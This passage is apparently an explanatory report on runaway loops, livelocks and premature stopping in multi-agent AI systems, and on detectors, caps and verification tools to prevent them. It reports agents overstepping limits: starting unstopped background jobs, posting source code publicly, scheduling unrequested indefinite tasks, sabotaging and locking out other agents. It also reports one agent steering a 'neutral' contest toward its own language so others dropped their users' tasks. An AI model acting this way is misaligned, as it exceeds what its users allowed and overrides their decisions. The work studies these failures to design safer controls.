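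Instructions to represent only the customer's interests didn't eliminate the problem. Reminding agents of their roles every few turns disrupted the conversation. Making each agent state its role in a separate field with every message worked best, lowering the rate to 9% in tests of GPT and Claude Sonnet models.

But echoing did not keep the agents talking indefinitely. About 93% of all conversations ended in a completed deal, and those with echoing were only slightly longer, at 9.6 turns compared with 8.7. The researchers looked for echoing only in completed conversations, so the study can't show whether echoing kept any of the others from finishing.

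Echoing may be a bigger problem for termination conditions that depend on who has agreed to what. If a copywriter agent starts acting as the reviewer and writes "approved", a keyword test that doesn't check who wrote the message will end the chat without a real review.

The completion rate suggests that agents can usually stop when the task has a recognizable end, such as a booking, and they have a tool for ending the conversation. Two agents chatting in a Discord room may have neither.

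### How often agents stop too late or too early

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published MAST, a classification of 14 types of failure in multi-agent systems. According to Sebin and colleagues, it is based on more than 1,600 recorded runs in seven frameworks. Repeating steps accounts for 15.7%, failing to recognize that the work should end for 12.4%, and stopping too early for 6.2%. These percentages are probably shares of all recorded failures, not of runs.

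*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) presents the same three percentages as results for its own agents. They match Cemri and colleagues' figures to the decimal point, so they probably come from the original study and shouldn't count as a replication.

Sebin and colleagues applied the classification to 310 new runs of an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems. The runs used Gemini-3-Flash, Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Kimi-K2 had particular trouble stopping at the right point. Compared with its successful runs, its failed runs showed increases of 46% in stopping too early and 43% in failing to recognize when to stop.

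Some repetition probably happens because an agent loses the record of a step and takes it again. GPT-OSS-120B lost track of the earlier conversation in 24% of runs, compared with 7% for Kimi-K2 and none for Gemini-3-Flash. In 92% of Kimi-K2's failures, its actions didn't match its reasoning. It often identified the right next step but then ran a redundant command, so a model may continue even after correctly concluding that it should stop.

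Sebin and colleagues advise developers to put loop control and termination outside the model. They report that changing prompts improved performance by at most about 15.6% in earlier experiments, while changing the system's structure improved it by up to 53%. The structural changes included both stricter rules for ending a run and an extra agent that summarized the work, so the figures don't isolate the benefit of better termination. Some of the researchers also helped create MAST.

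These rates may not apply to shared channels, because Sebin and colleagues studied an agent working with tools, not a group of agents answering one another. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the systems behind MAST shared an orchestrator and a workspace. It argues that repeated steps, as MAST defines them, don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. That claim seems too strong for a chat room, where agents have separate contexts but read the same messages. In the runaway exchange described in the Chinese-language Discord guide, agents repeated one another's answers.

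Agents sometimes stop too early in both settings. For example, an agent may submit its result while still waiting for another agent to answer a question. Public bug reports contain both errors. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* places them in a broader category of coordination and execution problems, which made up 22.0% of the issues it classified. One user of Flowise, a tool for building agents, reported that a chain of agents stopped after running only the first.

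### Detecting repeated messages and actions

A keyword or a tool call can end a conversation only if an agent recognizes that it should end. A repetition detector checks for signs that the conversation should end, even if no agent has noticed.

The simplest detector compares each new message or tool call with the last few. It compares tool calls by name and inputs, and messages by their text, ideally after converting it to lowercase and removing punctuation and timestamps. An operator might stop a conversation when the same message or call appears three times within ten turns. This check takes almost no compute and catches an agent that keeps retrying a failed command, but it misses two agents that thank each other in new words each time.

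A similarity score can catch messages that are nearly the same. One simple score divides the number of different words that two messages share by the number of different words in both together. Take these two messages from agents that disagree about date formats:

- "I changed the date to American order"
- "I changed the date to British order"

They share six of eight words, a score of 0.75. But the same is true of two messages from an agent making steady progress:

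- "Test 14 passed, moving on to test 15"
- "Test 15 passed, moving on to test 16"

No threshold on this score can stop the first pair without also stopping the second. Detectors can instead compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. This is better at recognizing a reworded thank-you, but it can also flag routine progress reports, because they have similar meanings too.

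A progress record tracks the state of the task instead of the wording of messages. After each round, a manager model answers fixed questions, such as whether the request is complete and what has changed since the last round. The software counts the rounds without progress and makes a new plan or stops when the count reaches a limit. Agent Framework's Magentic manager takes this general approach. The record's accuracy depends on the manager's information, though. If two agents keep reporting that they have fixed a document, a manager that reads only their reports may conclude that the work is going well.

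### A livelock without repeated messages

Comparing the task's state over time can catch loops that are not apparent from the messages. For example, the two agents that keep correcting each other's dates might share a file that gives a launch date of 5 June, which is 6/5 in the American order and 5/6 in the British. Each checks the file whenever the other reports a change and corrects the date, so the file alternates between the same two versions.

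| Turn | Agent's message | Date in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 5/6 |
| 1 | "Corrected a formatting slip in the launch notes." | 6/5 |
| 2 | "House style now applied throughout." | 5/6 |
| 3 | "I spotted an error on line one and fixed it." | 6/5 |
| 4 | "All done, the document is ready to publish." | 5/6 |

When agents alternate between two edits to a file, comparing their messages fails to detect the loop because no two messages are the same and they have few words in common. Comparing the file only with its previous version also fails, because the file changes on every turn and so appears to show progress. Comparing consecutive tool calls fails for the same reason, since each edit differs from the one before it.

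The software has to compare the file with all its earlier versions. It can do this cheaply by storing a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents that is, for practical purposes, different for every version:

```
after each turn:
    f = fingerprint of the shared file
    if f is different from the last fingerprint:
        add 1 to arrivals[f]
        if arrivals[f] = 3:
            pause the agents and alert a person
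    save f as the last fingerprint
```

If the software counts the starting version as the first arrival at 5/6, the second arrival comes on turn 2 and the third on turn 4, when the software pauses the agents. A limit of two would pause them on turn 2 but would also interrupt an agent that had simply undone a mistake.

The rule counts only turns that change the file, because otherwise three messages of ordinary discussion would trigger it. The operator needs a separate limit on turns without any change to catch two agents that only talk about the file.

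The result also depends on what the software includes in the fingerprint. If the agents add a line to a change log with each edit, the file is different every time, and the software never finds a match. The operator could leave out the log and any timestamps, but leaving out too much causes false alarms. For example, a coding agent may try a change, see a test fail, restore the old code and try something else. The code returns to the same version each time, but the agent learns something from the test results. Including those results in the fingerprint would prevent the false alarm.

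Some tasks have no file or record to compare. Two agents discussing a company outing, for example, change only the conversation, so the software has to rely on the messages or a cap.

### False alarms and missed loops

Repetition by itself is a poor sign of failure. Sebin and colleagues found repeated steps in more than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs. An agent that has restarted a service, for example, needs to check the same measurement several times to see whether the service has recovered. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found repeated steps in 71% of successful runs with Gemini-3-Flash but only 59% of failed ones, so a detector that stopped every run with a repeated step would have stopped a larger share of the successes.

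Comparing results as well as actions would prevent some of these false alarms. If an agent checks a service's error rate five times and the rate keeps falling, the agent is probably waiting for a repair to take effect. If the result never changes, the agent may be stuck, or the repair may be slow. In that case, a time limit is a better test than a limit on repeated checks.

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if loops are rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 conversations are loops, and a detector catches 90% of loops but also stops 5% of normal conversations. It would stop 18 loops and 49 normal conversations, so 73% of its alarms would be false.

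A hard cap limits the cost of the two missed loops. With a cap of 50 messages of 200 tokens each, a missed loop would cost about 90 cents at the Sonnet prices used earlier, without caching. Without a cap, it could cost far more. With the cap, interrupting 49 useful conversations to save less than $2 would make little sense.

An operator can also make false alarms less disruptive by having the detector pause the conversation instead of ending it. The software could then show a person the repeated actions, or the two versions of the file, and let them decide whether to resume. For agents that send emails or make payments, the operator should accept more false alarms, because a few repeated actions could do more harm than a long, pointless chat.

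## Checking that a limit covers the loop

A hard cap limits the cost of a loop only if it counts the turns that repeat. Suppose a writing agent may take up to ten turns on each draft of a report. A reviewing agent then approves the draft or rejects it, and each rejection starts the writer again:

```
repeat:
    run the writer for up to 10 turns
    run the reviewer for 1 turn
until the reviewer approves
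```

The writer's count resets with each draft, just as AutoGen's message cap resets with each run. If the reviewer never approves a draft, the agents never stop, even though the writer always stays within its cap. After 30 rejected drafts, they may have taken 330 turns.

A cap of five drafts would hold the total to 55 turns, but only if the writer keeps its own cap. A writer with no cap could get stuck on the first draft, and the software would never count a second one. Nested loops therefore need a cap at every level, or a single budget that counts the turns at all levels.

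In general, a limit covers a loop if every pass around the loop uses up part of the limit and nothing refills it in between. A sliding-window limit, which refills as time passes, doesn't cover a slow loop.

*λ_A* (Liu, 2026) proves that a loop capped at n steps ends after at most n steps, provided that every model and tool call inside it ends. The proof also assumes that each step starts at most one further step, so it doesn't apply to cascades.

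Liu also built a program that looks for missing limits in agents' configuration files. Among 835 files from GitHub, 483 didn't give the agent a tool for ending its run. In 300 of these, the framework's own code could end the run, and another 95 set a maximum number of steps. The program found no stopping mechanism in the remaining 88.

Some of those 88 agents may have a limit elsewhere. Liu checked 50 of the tool's error reports, covering several kinds of missing setting, against the rest of each project. Of these, 23 were false alarms because the setting was in the code or in an environment variable. A search for missing limits also wouldn't catch the writer and reviewer, since the writer has a limit.

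### Finding loops that no limit covers

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a tool called IAL-Scan that checks whether a limit applies to the path that repeats. It reads a project's Python code without running it, in four steps:

1. It lists the parts of the code that matter for loops, such as calls to models and tools, additions to the conversation history, conditions for continuing, exits and limits. It recognizes these in eight agent frameworks, where a loop may come from a setting or a link between agents instead of an ordinary loop command.
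2. It connects these parts in a graph. An arrow from one part to another means that the first can lead to the second, for example through a function call or a handoff.
3. It searches the graph for cycles and keeps those that an agent can reach and that repeat something costly or keep adding to stored data.
4. It checks whether an effective limit covers each cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit, because the model may never produce that output.

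In the writer and reviewer example, the graph has an arrow from the writer to the reviewer and another back to the writer. The ten-turn cap applies to the writer's run and doesn't restrict how often the software can follow the arrow back, so the tool should report the cycle.

In the open-source project Bisheng, the code for calling one company's models keeps calling the model for as long as the model requests tools. After each request for a web search, the code adds two messages to the history and calls the model again, so the model reads a longer history each time. The code's `break` statement ends only the inner loop, which goes through the tools requested in one response, and nothing limits the outer loop.

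Hou and colleagues found another case in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty response, the software adds the instruction "Respond with a real output" and tries again, with no limit on attempts.

The researchers ran the tool on 6,549 projects. It reported 74 possible failures, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

| Type of failure | Confirmed failures | Projects |
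|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Multi-agent chats without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loops without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the system without a limit | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

The multi-agent chats are closest to runaway replies in a shared channel, while the writer and reviewer would belong in the last row. In 26 of the 68 failures, the developers had relied on the model to end the loop. In 19, the loop also kept adding to the history or other stored data, so it could fill the model's context.

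### What the 91.9% figure means

Of the tool's 74 reports, 68 were correct, a precision of 91.9%. The six false alarms were real cycles, but the tool had missed the limit on each one. One agent, for example, relied on a framework's default limit of three iterations.

This precision depends heavily on a language model. Analysis of the code alone produced 340 candidates, and 20% of them were real failures. GPT-5.5 then reviewed the relevant code and removed most of the false alarms. Hou and colleagues repeated the whole process twice and found 64 and then 60 of the same 68 failures. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, they found only 41.

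Turning off the coverage check had a modest effect. The number of candidates rose from 340 to 365, and the final reports included 60 of the confirmed failures instead of 68. GPT-5.5 could also reject a candidate for having a clear limit, so it probably filtered out some of the same candidates as the check.

OpenAI's Codex, a general coding agent also using GPT-5.5, was a weaker substitute. It found 50 of the 68 failures in the 264 projects that had at least one candidate. It had three minutes per project and ran out of time or hit an error in 75 projects.

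The study doesn't show how common these failures are. The 47 affected projects make up 0.7% of the total, but nobody knows how many failures the tool missed. The researchers looked for missed failures by reviewing 239 places that Codex or a direct GPT-5.5 analysis had flagged and their own tool had not, and they found seven. But this check covered only the same 264 projects, so it can't reveal failures in the other 6,285.

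The study also excludes loops that can be recognized only from what the messages mean. For example, two agents that keep correcting each other's date formats might pass every structural check. If the agents have separate codebases and communicate through Discord, neither codebase contains the whole cycle, so a tool that analyzes one project at a time would be unlikely to find it.

Two of the researchers confirmed failures by reviewing the code. A confirmed failure is therefore a loop that could continue without a limit, not one that anyone saw do so.

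### Checking a protocol before the agents run

Developers can also check how agents will coordinate before writing or running the full system. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li et al., 2026) does this with a model checker, a program that takes a simplified description of the system, called a model, and explores every state it can reach.

In TraceFix, Claude Opus 4.6 reads a description of the task and lists the agents, the message channels between them, and the locks that reserve a shared resource for one agent at a time. It then writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, a language that resembles pseudocode. Where an agent has a choice, such as approving a draft or requesting changes, the design includes both options.

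The model checker tries every choice and every order in which the agents could act. If it finds a fault, it produces a counterexample, the exact sequence of steps that leads to the fault. Claude uses the counterexample to revise the design and runs the checker again, repeating this until the checker finds no more faults.

A design that passes has four properties:

- It can't reach a deadlock, a state in which no agent can act because they are all waiting.
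- Two agents never hold the same lock at once.
- No lock is still held when the agents finish.
- No messages remain unread when the agents finish.

These results hold for a fixed number of agents and, by default, at most three waiting messages per channel. If a fourth message could arrive, the checker reports a fault instead of ignoring the possibility.

TraceFix doesn't check whether the agents will ever finish. Xia and colleagues left this out because some valid processes have no fixed end, such as a review in which the reviewer may keep rejecting the work. The writer and reviewer would pass TraceFix's checks because one of them can always act. A developer who wants the work to end has to cap the number of drafts and check separately that the cap covers the loop.

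### When an agent stops too early

One of the test tasks shows that ending an agent's work can itself block the others. Seven agents produce a survey paper: four researchers, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor. In Claude's first design, the analyst handled one request from each researcher and then finished. The model checker found a sequence of 97 steps that ended in deadlock:

1. The analyst answers all four researchers and stops.
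2. The reviewer asks the fourth researcher for a revision.
3. The researcher sends new data to the analyst and waits for figures that will never arrive.
4. The reviewer waits for the revised section, and the editor waits for the reviewer's approval.

A limit of four requests failed because a revision could produce a fifth. The limit probably looked reasonable because there were four researchers. Claude changed the design so the analyst kept accepting requests until every researcher was finished. The reviewer had a similar fault, since it stopped after a set number of approvals, and a second repair fixed it. The checker then explored 7.7 million states without finding another fault.

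This mistake was fairly common. Of 29 repair attempts across all the tasks, 20 addressed deadlocks, and six of those 20 involved a central agent that finished before the agents depending on it.

The repaired design has no deadlock, but the reviewer can still request revisions forever. To solve both problems, a developer could cap the revisions and keep the analyst available until the revisions end. With at most three revisions per researcher and one data request for each version, the analyst would receive no more than 16 requests. When a researcher reaches the cap, the reviewer would have to accept the section or pass it to a person, then tell the other agents that it is finished. If the software just stopped the researcher, the reviewer could be left waiting again.

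### How verified protocols performed

Xia and colleagues tested TraceFix on 48 tasks they had designed. Thirty designs passed the first check, and the others passed after one to four repairs. A later check of one of the hardest designs did not finish within five minutes at the default limit of three waiting messages, so that design had probably passed originally with a lower limit or in a simplified form. Simplifying a design to make it easier to check can remove behavior that the real task needs.

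The researchers then had agents carry out the tasks in simulations, some with deliberate tool failures. The table shows the results for GPT-5-mini, with 432 runs per method.

| Method | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol in the prompts, with a monitor that blocks undeclared channels and locks | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Verified protocol in the prompts, without that monitor | 69.7% | 21.1% |
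| Software handles all messages and locks for the agents | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Shared chat room | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The strictest method had the fewest deadlocks and livelocks, but it often left work unfinished because the software couldn't adapt when a tool failed. The chat room did worst on both measures, but the comparison doesn't show that chat itself was the cause, because the agents there also had no locks. Of their tool calls, 61.2% involved a resource that another agent was using.

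A second experiment measured the effect of the repairs more directly. In 270 runs on 15 tasks, agents under the same monitor used either a design that had passed the model checker or one that had failed it. Deadlock or livelock occurred in 14.1% of runs with the designs that had passed and 31.1% with those that had failed. The difference was largest when tools failed. Both experiments used small models, so the rates may differ for stronger ones.

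### Deadlock freedom by construction

A developer can also use a language in which every valid program is free of deadlocks. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) introduces such a language and ZipperGen, a system that runs it. A message sequence chart is a diagram with a vertical line for each participant and arrows for the messages between them.

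The developer writes one program for the whole group, and ZipperGen derives a separate program for each agent. It derives the send and receive instructions for each message from the same line of the original program, so every instruction to wait for a message has a matching instruction to send it. One agent makes each decision, and its program automatically sends that decision to the other agents involved.

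In the researchers' example, two language models assess whether a patient has a condition. If their answers differ, they exchange reasons and try again. The first model's program controls the loop and signals to the second model's program before each round whether to continue. Similarly, the survey task could have avoided its deadlock if the reviewer's program had controlled the revisions and signaled to the analyst's program whether there would be another round.

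Bollig and colleagues prove that the agents can reach the end of the program from any point in a run, and they checked the proof with the software Lean. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the agents will reach it. The writer and reviewer can always reach the end too, because the reviewer could approve the next draft. The researchers assume that every loop eventually ends and leave model calls that never return for future work.

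The diagnosis example also has a maximum number of rounds, but this limit depends on an ordinary function that adds one to a counter. If a bug left the counter unchanged, the program would still be free of deadlocks, but the two models could disagree forever. Even with a proof of deadlock freedom, it is therefore still necessary to check that the counter works and that the loop depends on it.

The researchers didn't measure how often the method prevents failures in practice, but they ran a small test in which language models wrote the group program themselves, for an arithmetic task divided among three calculators. GPT-4.1 produced a valid program on its first attempt in all ten trials, but only six of those programs gave the right answer. Three of the six models tested never produced a valid program, even with eight attempts per trial. ZipperGen rejected the invalid programs before running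 them, but it couldn't detect when a valid program did the wrong calculation.

### When agents act outside the protocol

A proof about a protocol applies to real agents only if they follow the protocol. TraceFix's monitor checks that each message uses a declared channel and a permitted label. In 432 runs with each model, it rejected 1,354 operations with GPT-5-mini, or about three per run, and 2,350 with the weaker GPT-5-nano.

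The monitor doesn't check the order of the steps, which appears only in the agents' prompts. An analyst agent could therefore announce that it had finished while a researcher still needed figures, as long as it used the right channel and label. Xia and colleagues attribute the deadlocks that remain under the monitor to steps taken out of order. They suggest that the software track each agent's position in the protocol and reject steps that come too early or too late.

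*Concordat* (2026) describes enforcing a protocol by changing which tools the model can use on each turn. In the survey task, for example, the software could withhold the tool for finishing until every researcher was done. In ZipperGen, ordinary code sends and receives the messages and controls their order, and the model supplies only some of the content.

These methods control only the messages that pass through them. Suppose the survey agents also have a tool for posting in Slack, where the analyst and a researcher keep triggering each other with mentions. This exchange isn't part of the verified design, and TraceFix's monitor wouldn't stop it because it doesn't restrict the agents' other tools. ZipperGen has a similar gap if a workflow calls a function that can post in Slack.

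An operator who runs all the agents can close this gap by removing their separate messaging tools and having the protocol's software do all the posting. Each agent's turn admission rules would also have to reject messages from any other source. That isn't possible when the agents have different owners, so each operator still needs a total budget for their own agent that includes turns started outside the protocol.

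## Loops that start by accident or from ordinary requests

In the study by Shapira and colleagues, agents on Discord kept answering one another until their owner panicked and shut down one of them, Flux. The researchers later found that a user had been stepping in every few messages to get the agents to write more, so they had not been in an endless loop.

Each exchange would presumably have ended after a few messages if no one had intervened. If each intervention led to five agent messages on average, the reproduction number was about 0.8, too low for a chain to sustain itself. But a chain can look endless when a person keeps restarting it.

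A count of agent messages since the last human message would have shown the difference, because it would have kept returning to zero. The user kept making new requests, so a budget for each request wouldn't have ended this exchange, but a limit on how many turns one user can start would have.

### Four attempts to start a loop

After the false alarm, the researchers tried to produce a real loop. Someone who didn't own the agents made four attempts on Discord. All four used an agent named Ash, and two also used Flux, which was evidently running again. Both agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

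The person first asked Ash to look for recently changed files and to keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one file, which a scheduled job had updated. It checked less and less often for about three minutes, then declared the files stable and stopped. Ash could stop because the request included a stopping condition that it could meet. If the scheduled job had rewritten the file every few seconds, Ash would have needed another condition, such as a maximum number of checks.

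The next request made that kind of ending harder to reach. The person asked Ash to write the time of its latest check into a file and to monitor that file for signs that it was out of date, so each check would change the file. Ash started two background programs to do this in its place, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and announced that the setup was complete. Neither program had a stopping condition.

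When the person asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources, programs that would be hard to stop later, and conflicts over the files. It still left the two existing programs running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

A cap on turns or tokens would not have stopped these programs because, after an agent's turn started them, they ran as ordinary code without calling a model. The operating system could stop any background program after an hour unless the owner had approved a longer run. The agents in this study had unrestricted access to the command line, so they could easily have bypassed a time limit built only into their tools.

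For the third attempt, the person asked Ash to contact Flux and compare notes on their recent projects. Flux saw its own earlier Discord messages tagged with its user ID and mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code publicly to compare it with the supposed copy's. Ash identified the mistake but didn't intervene. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion and ended the conversation.

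Preventing an agent's own messages from triggering it doesn't prevent this mistake, so the software also has to label them clearly in the history as the agent's own. The journalist Evan Ratliff describes the opposite mistake in the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026). He had two AI copies of himself talk by phone. They asked about each other's children, who had the same names, and neither remarked on the coincidence. Operators therefore shouldn't rely on a model to work out who is speaking.

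The last request produced the nine-day conversation. The person told Ash and Flux to reply to each other's messages, each time giving their thoughts and asking a follow-up question, and then gave them a question about how agents coordinate. The agents designed a coordination protocol and wrote it up as a skill, a set of instructions that agents can reuse. Flux also scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

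Only this one of the four attempts led to a lasting conversation, and the person had explicitly asked for one. It shows that agents may follow an open-ended instruction for days, but not that they would have kept talking that long without one. The coordination project and the scheduled job are more surprising, because the person hadn't asked for either.

The reported total of about 60,000 tokens would cost at most 90 cents at the Sonnet prices used earlier. But if that total counts only the text of the messages, the full bill could have been much larger. For example, 300 messages of 200 tokens each contain 60,000 tokens. If the agents reread the whole history before each message, they would also use about 9 million input tokens, which would cost $27 without caching. OpenClaw compresses long histories, so the actual cost would probably have been lower.

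A total budget for the original request would have ended the relay, but mention gating and OpenClaw's limit on pairs of bots would not reliably have done so. Flux's scheduled job needed a separate control, because it could continue even if the owner stopped messages from triggering turns. Software that let agents schedule jobs only in turns their owner had started would have blocked Flux's job but not the relay, which needed only ordinary replies.

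Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen. Four attempts with two agents on one model are too few to estimate how often they do, and the study's two Claude agents didn't take part in these attempts. Scheduled tasks often failed to run during the study, so the results may understate what background jobs would do in a more reliable system. The researchers conclude that all four attempts used a disproportionate amount of computing resources, which seems too strong for the file check that ended after about three minutes.

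### An agent with no way to stop listening

In another case from the study, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but replied again whenever someone new addressed it.

Ash had earlier published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, complained and dismissed each remedy Ash offered as inadequate. Ash removed the researchers' names from its memory files and eventually agreed to leave the server. After Ash spent more than an hour promising to go, its owner told it that the server was Ash's, and Ash agreed to stay.

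Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash had no way to filter incoming messages or stop processing them. Each new message started a turn, which Ash used to repeat that it would not respond. The seven-agent team on Discord had a similar problem when its agents kept announcing that they were staying silent.

A mute tool would have enforced Ash's announcement. Once Ash called the tool, the software would reject further messages at turn admission, so the model wouldn't have to decide again whether to reply each time someone wrote.

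But a mute tool could also make it easier to put an agent out of service. Ash had already begun refusing requests from people outside the dispute. If it had been able to mute the whole server, Alex might have pressured it into becoming unavailable to everyone. It would be safer to let the agent mute one conversation at a time and let its owner unmute it.

### The weekend conversation at HurumoAI

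The AI agents at Ratliff's company, HurumoAI, got into a long exchange without any instruction to keep talking. He built them with Maty Bohacek, a Stanford student and AI researcher, mainly on the Lindy AI platform. Ratliff told Clearer Thinking that the agents did nothing until something triggered them, such as a calendar alert, an email or a Slack message. In a group conversation, they could also trigger one another.

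One agent would describe a weekend hike, another would say it loved the trail, and others would respond. Ratliff says such conversations can continue for hours and, as far as he can tell, stop only when the platform runs out of credits.

Accounts differ on how the best-known exchange, about a company outing, ended. Science News reported that the agents stopped only when their prepaid credit ran out, while R&D World reported that they exchanged more than 150 messages in two hours and used $30 before Ratliff shut them down. Ratliff's own description of how these conversations end fits the Science News version better, so the message count from R&D World is less certain.

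If the count is right, the agents posted just over one message a minute, which is too slow to exceed OpenClaw's default limit for a pair of bots. The average cost would have been about 20 cents a message, roughly twice the earlier estimate for two agents exchanging short messages without caching. The cost may have been higher because each message triggered several agents, or because the agents also read parts of their memory files. The file for Kyle, the agent that served as chief executive, had grown to about 300 pages by the time of the interview.

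The agents had no clear rule for when to stop. A cap of 20 messages for the whole exchange would have limited the cost to about $4 at the average price per message, and probably less, because the agents had less history to reread early on.

Ratliff now tells his agents in their prompts to contribute only once or twice to certain conversations. This may shorten a discussion, but only if each model follows the instruction. The turn limit that he and Bohacek introduced for meetings is more dependable if the software enforces it.

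Being chief executive didn't help Kyle either. According to Science News, the role existed only in Kyle's written instructions, and the system gave Kyle no control over the other agents. Kyle could have told everyone to stop planning the outing, but that message might have triggered more replies. To end the conversation reliably, Kyle would have needed a tool that stopped the other agents' turns.

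An ordinary request can also cause repeated contact with people outside the system. In the same interview, the podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, says he clicked a button to reserve a table at a Thai restaurant without realizing an AI agent would make the booking by phone. The agent kept calling the restaurant for two days, and he couldn't work out how to turn it off. A cap on attempts would have limited the calls, and a visible stop button would have let Greenberg end them.

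### Overnight chats in Project Vend

Putting one agent in charge of another doesn't necessarily keep either on task. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a modified version of Claude named Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office as an experiment. Claudius lost money, and employees persuaded it to sell some products at a substantial loss.

Anthropic later added a chief executive agent named Seymour Cash to oversee Claudius and another agent. According to The Decoder, direct discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of giveaways halved. But Seymour Cash approved Claudius's requests to offer customers special deals eight times as often as it refused them.

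The developers also found chat logs in which the two agents spent nights discussing "eternal transcendence" and "infinite perfection" instead of sales. Seymour Cash was supposed to supervise Claudius but helped keep the conversation going, so the shop needed a termination condition that didn't depend on either agent's judgment.

The software could check the shop's records and pause the conversation after ten messages without a change to an order, a price or the stock. The operator could also stop the two agents from messaging each other at night unless a new order or delivery required it. A fixed message cap would be simpler, but it might cut off a useful discussion about a difficult order.

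The cause of the conversations is unclear. Greenberg says AI models often drift into spiritual language when they talk to each other for a long time, and he doesn't think anyone really understands why. Ratliff says his own agents keep to startup talk, but he has let them talk for only 30 minutes to an hour at a time. He also says that small changes to a prompt can greatly affect behavior, and that Anthropic has not released the full prompts for experiments such as the vending machine. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much of the overnight talk came from the agents' instructions.

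### Millions of requests to a shared queue

Agents can also affect one another without exchanging messages. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, the agents set up background programs that checked the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117 jobs.

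Sending requests faster can help one agent claim the next free place before the others, but it doesn't increase the system's capacity. If only one agent slows down, it may lose its place to one that doesn't. Each agent therefore has a reason to keep sending requests, even though all of them would benefit if they all sent fewer.

Limits on chat messages and budgets for model calls don't cover these requests, because ordinary programs send them. The queue itself has to enforce a limit. Ten programs that each send 30 requests a second produce 1.08 million requests an hour. If the queue accepted only one request a minute from each agent, the total would fall to 600. The limit should apply to each agent, not each program, or an agent could get around it by starting more programs.

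A better design would let each agent submit a job once and wait for a notification. The queue could process the jobs in order as capacity became available, so agents would gain nothing by asking repeatedly.

Agents that use the same model may also make the same choice at the same time. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started building a game at once, and 18 gave their separate versions of the code the same name. If similar agents received a message from a busy queue to try again in a minute, many might return together and overload it again. Adding a random delay to each agent's wait would spread out the requests. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all use the same model.

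Anthropic suggests that a central forum could help agents agree on rules for using shared resources, depending on the model and its instructions. In its own experiments, a forum wasn't always enough. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents a forum, a shared code store and 12 hours to build a text-based game. In the groups of 80, agents using Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the code and agents using Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few became part of the game. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

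Newer models completed most of the changes they proposed. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely by having each agent work on its own files, while Sonnet 5 completed a high share even when agents worked on the same files. Prompts that assigned roles or named one agent as chief executive made little difference. A stricter approach would require each agent to complete or withdraw its current change before proposing another, so that unfinished work would pile up more slowly.

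### Conflicting tasks on one server

Anthropic also tested what happens when agents have incompatible instructions, after observing similar behavior in real use. Three copies of the same model each had to convert a program on a shared server from Python to another language. Each copy had a different target language, and none knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model it tested.

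This resembles the earlier example of two agents that keep correcting each other's dates, but the consequences were more serious. All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were deliberately obstructing them. They began to sabotage one another's work and protect their own. Sometimes they used programs that continued the interference automatically, so pausing the agents' turns might not have ended the conflict.

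Anthropic classified an episode as ending by force if one of the three agents locked the others out, by passivity if all but one stopped taking part, and by truce if all three agreed on how to resolve the conflict. Some conflicts were still unresolved when the episode ended.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement, and these two models left dozens unresolved. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models reached a settlement within two hours.

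Anthropic reports that the Mythos models often locked out the other agents before they settled the dispute, so the 98% figure doesn't mean that Mythos 5 usually avoided conflict. In many of the successful episodes, the agents apologized, removed the harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a person to intervene.

Even a peaceful settlement between agents may not be what their users want. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to decide which language performed best. In one, the agent assigned to Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would probably favor Rust. The other two agents accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had assigned. This ended the conflict, but the agents made a choice that their users should have made.

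Message caps and mention gating wouldn't have prevented these conflicts, because the agents affected one another through the server. The most direct control would have been a lock that let only one agent change the program at a time. When a second agent requested the lock, the software could have compared the two tasks and asked a person to choose a language. If the software had only given each agent the lock in turn, the agents could still have replaced one another's work indefinitely.

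The agents' permissions would also have had to stop them from bypassing the lock or shutting one another out. In at least one episode, an agent had full administrative control of the server, so it could have changed any protection there. The operator would have had to enforce the lock from another machine.

Software that kept a record of the program's earlier versions could have detected the loop if the lock failed. Suppose the agents keep replacing one another's versions in the order Rust, TypeScript and Go. If the software pauses the agents when the same version appears for the third time, it will stop them at the seventh replacement, when Rust returns. If each agent keeps editing its code, the versions may never match exactly, so the software should compare the programs' languages instead of their full code.

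### Channels that nobody set up

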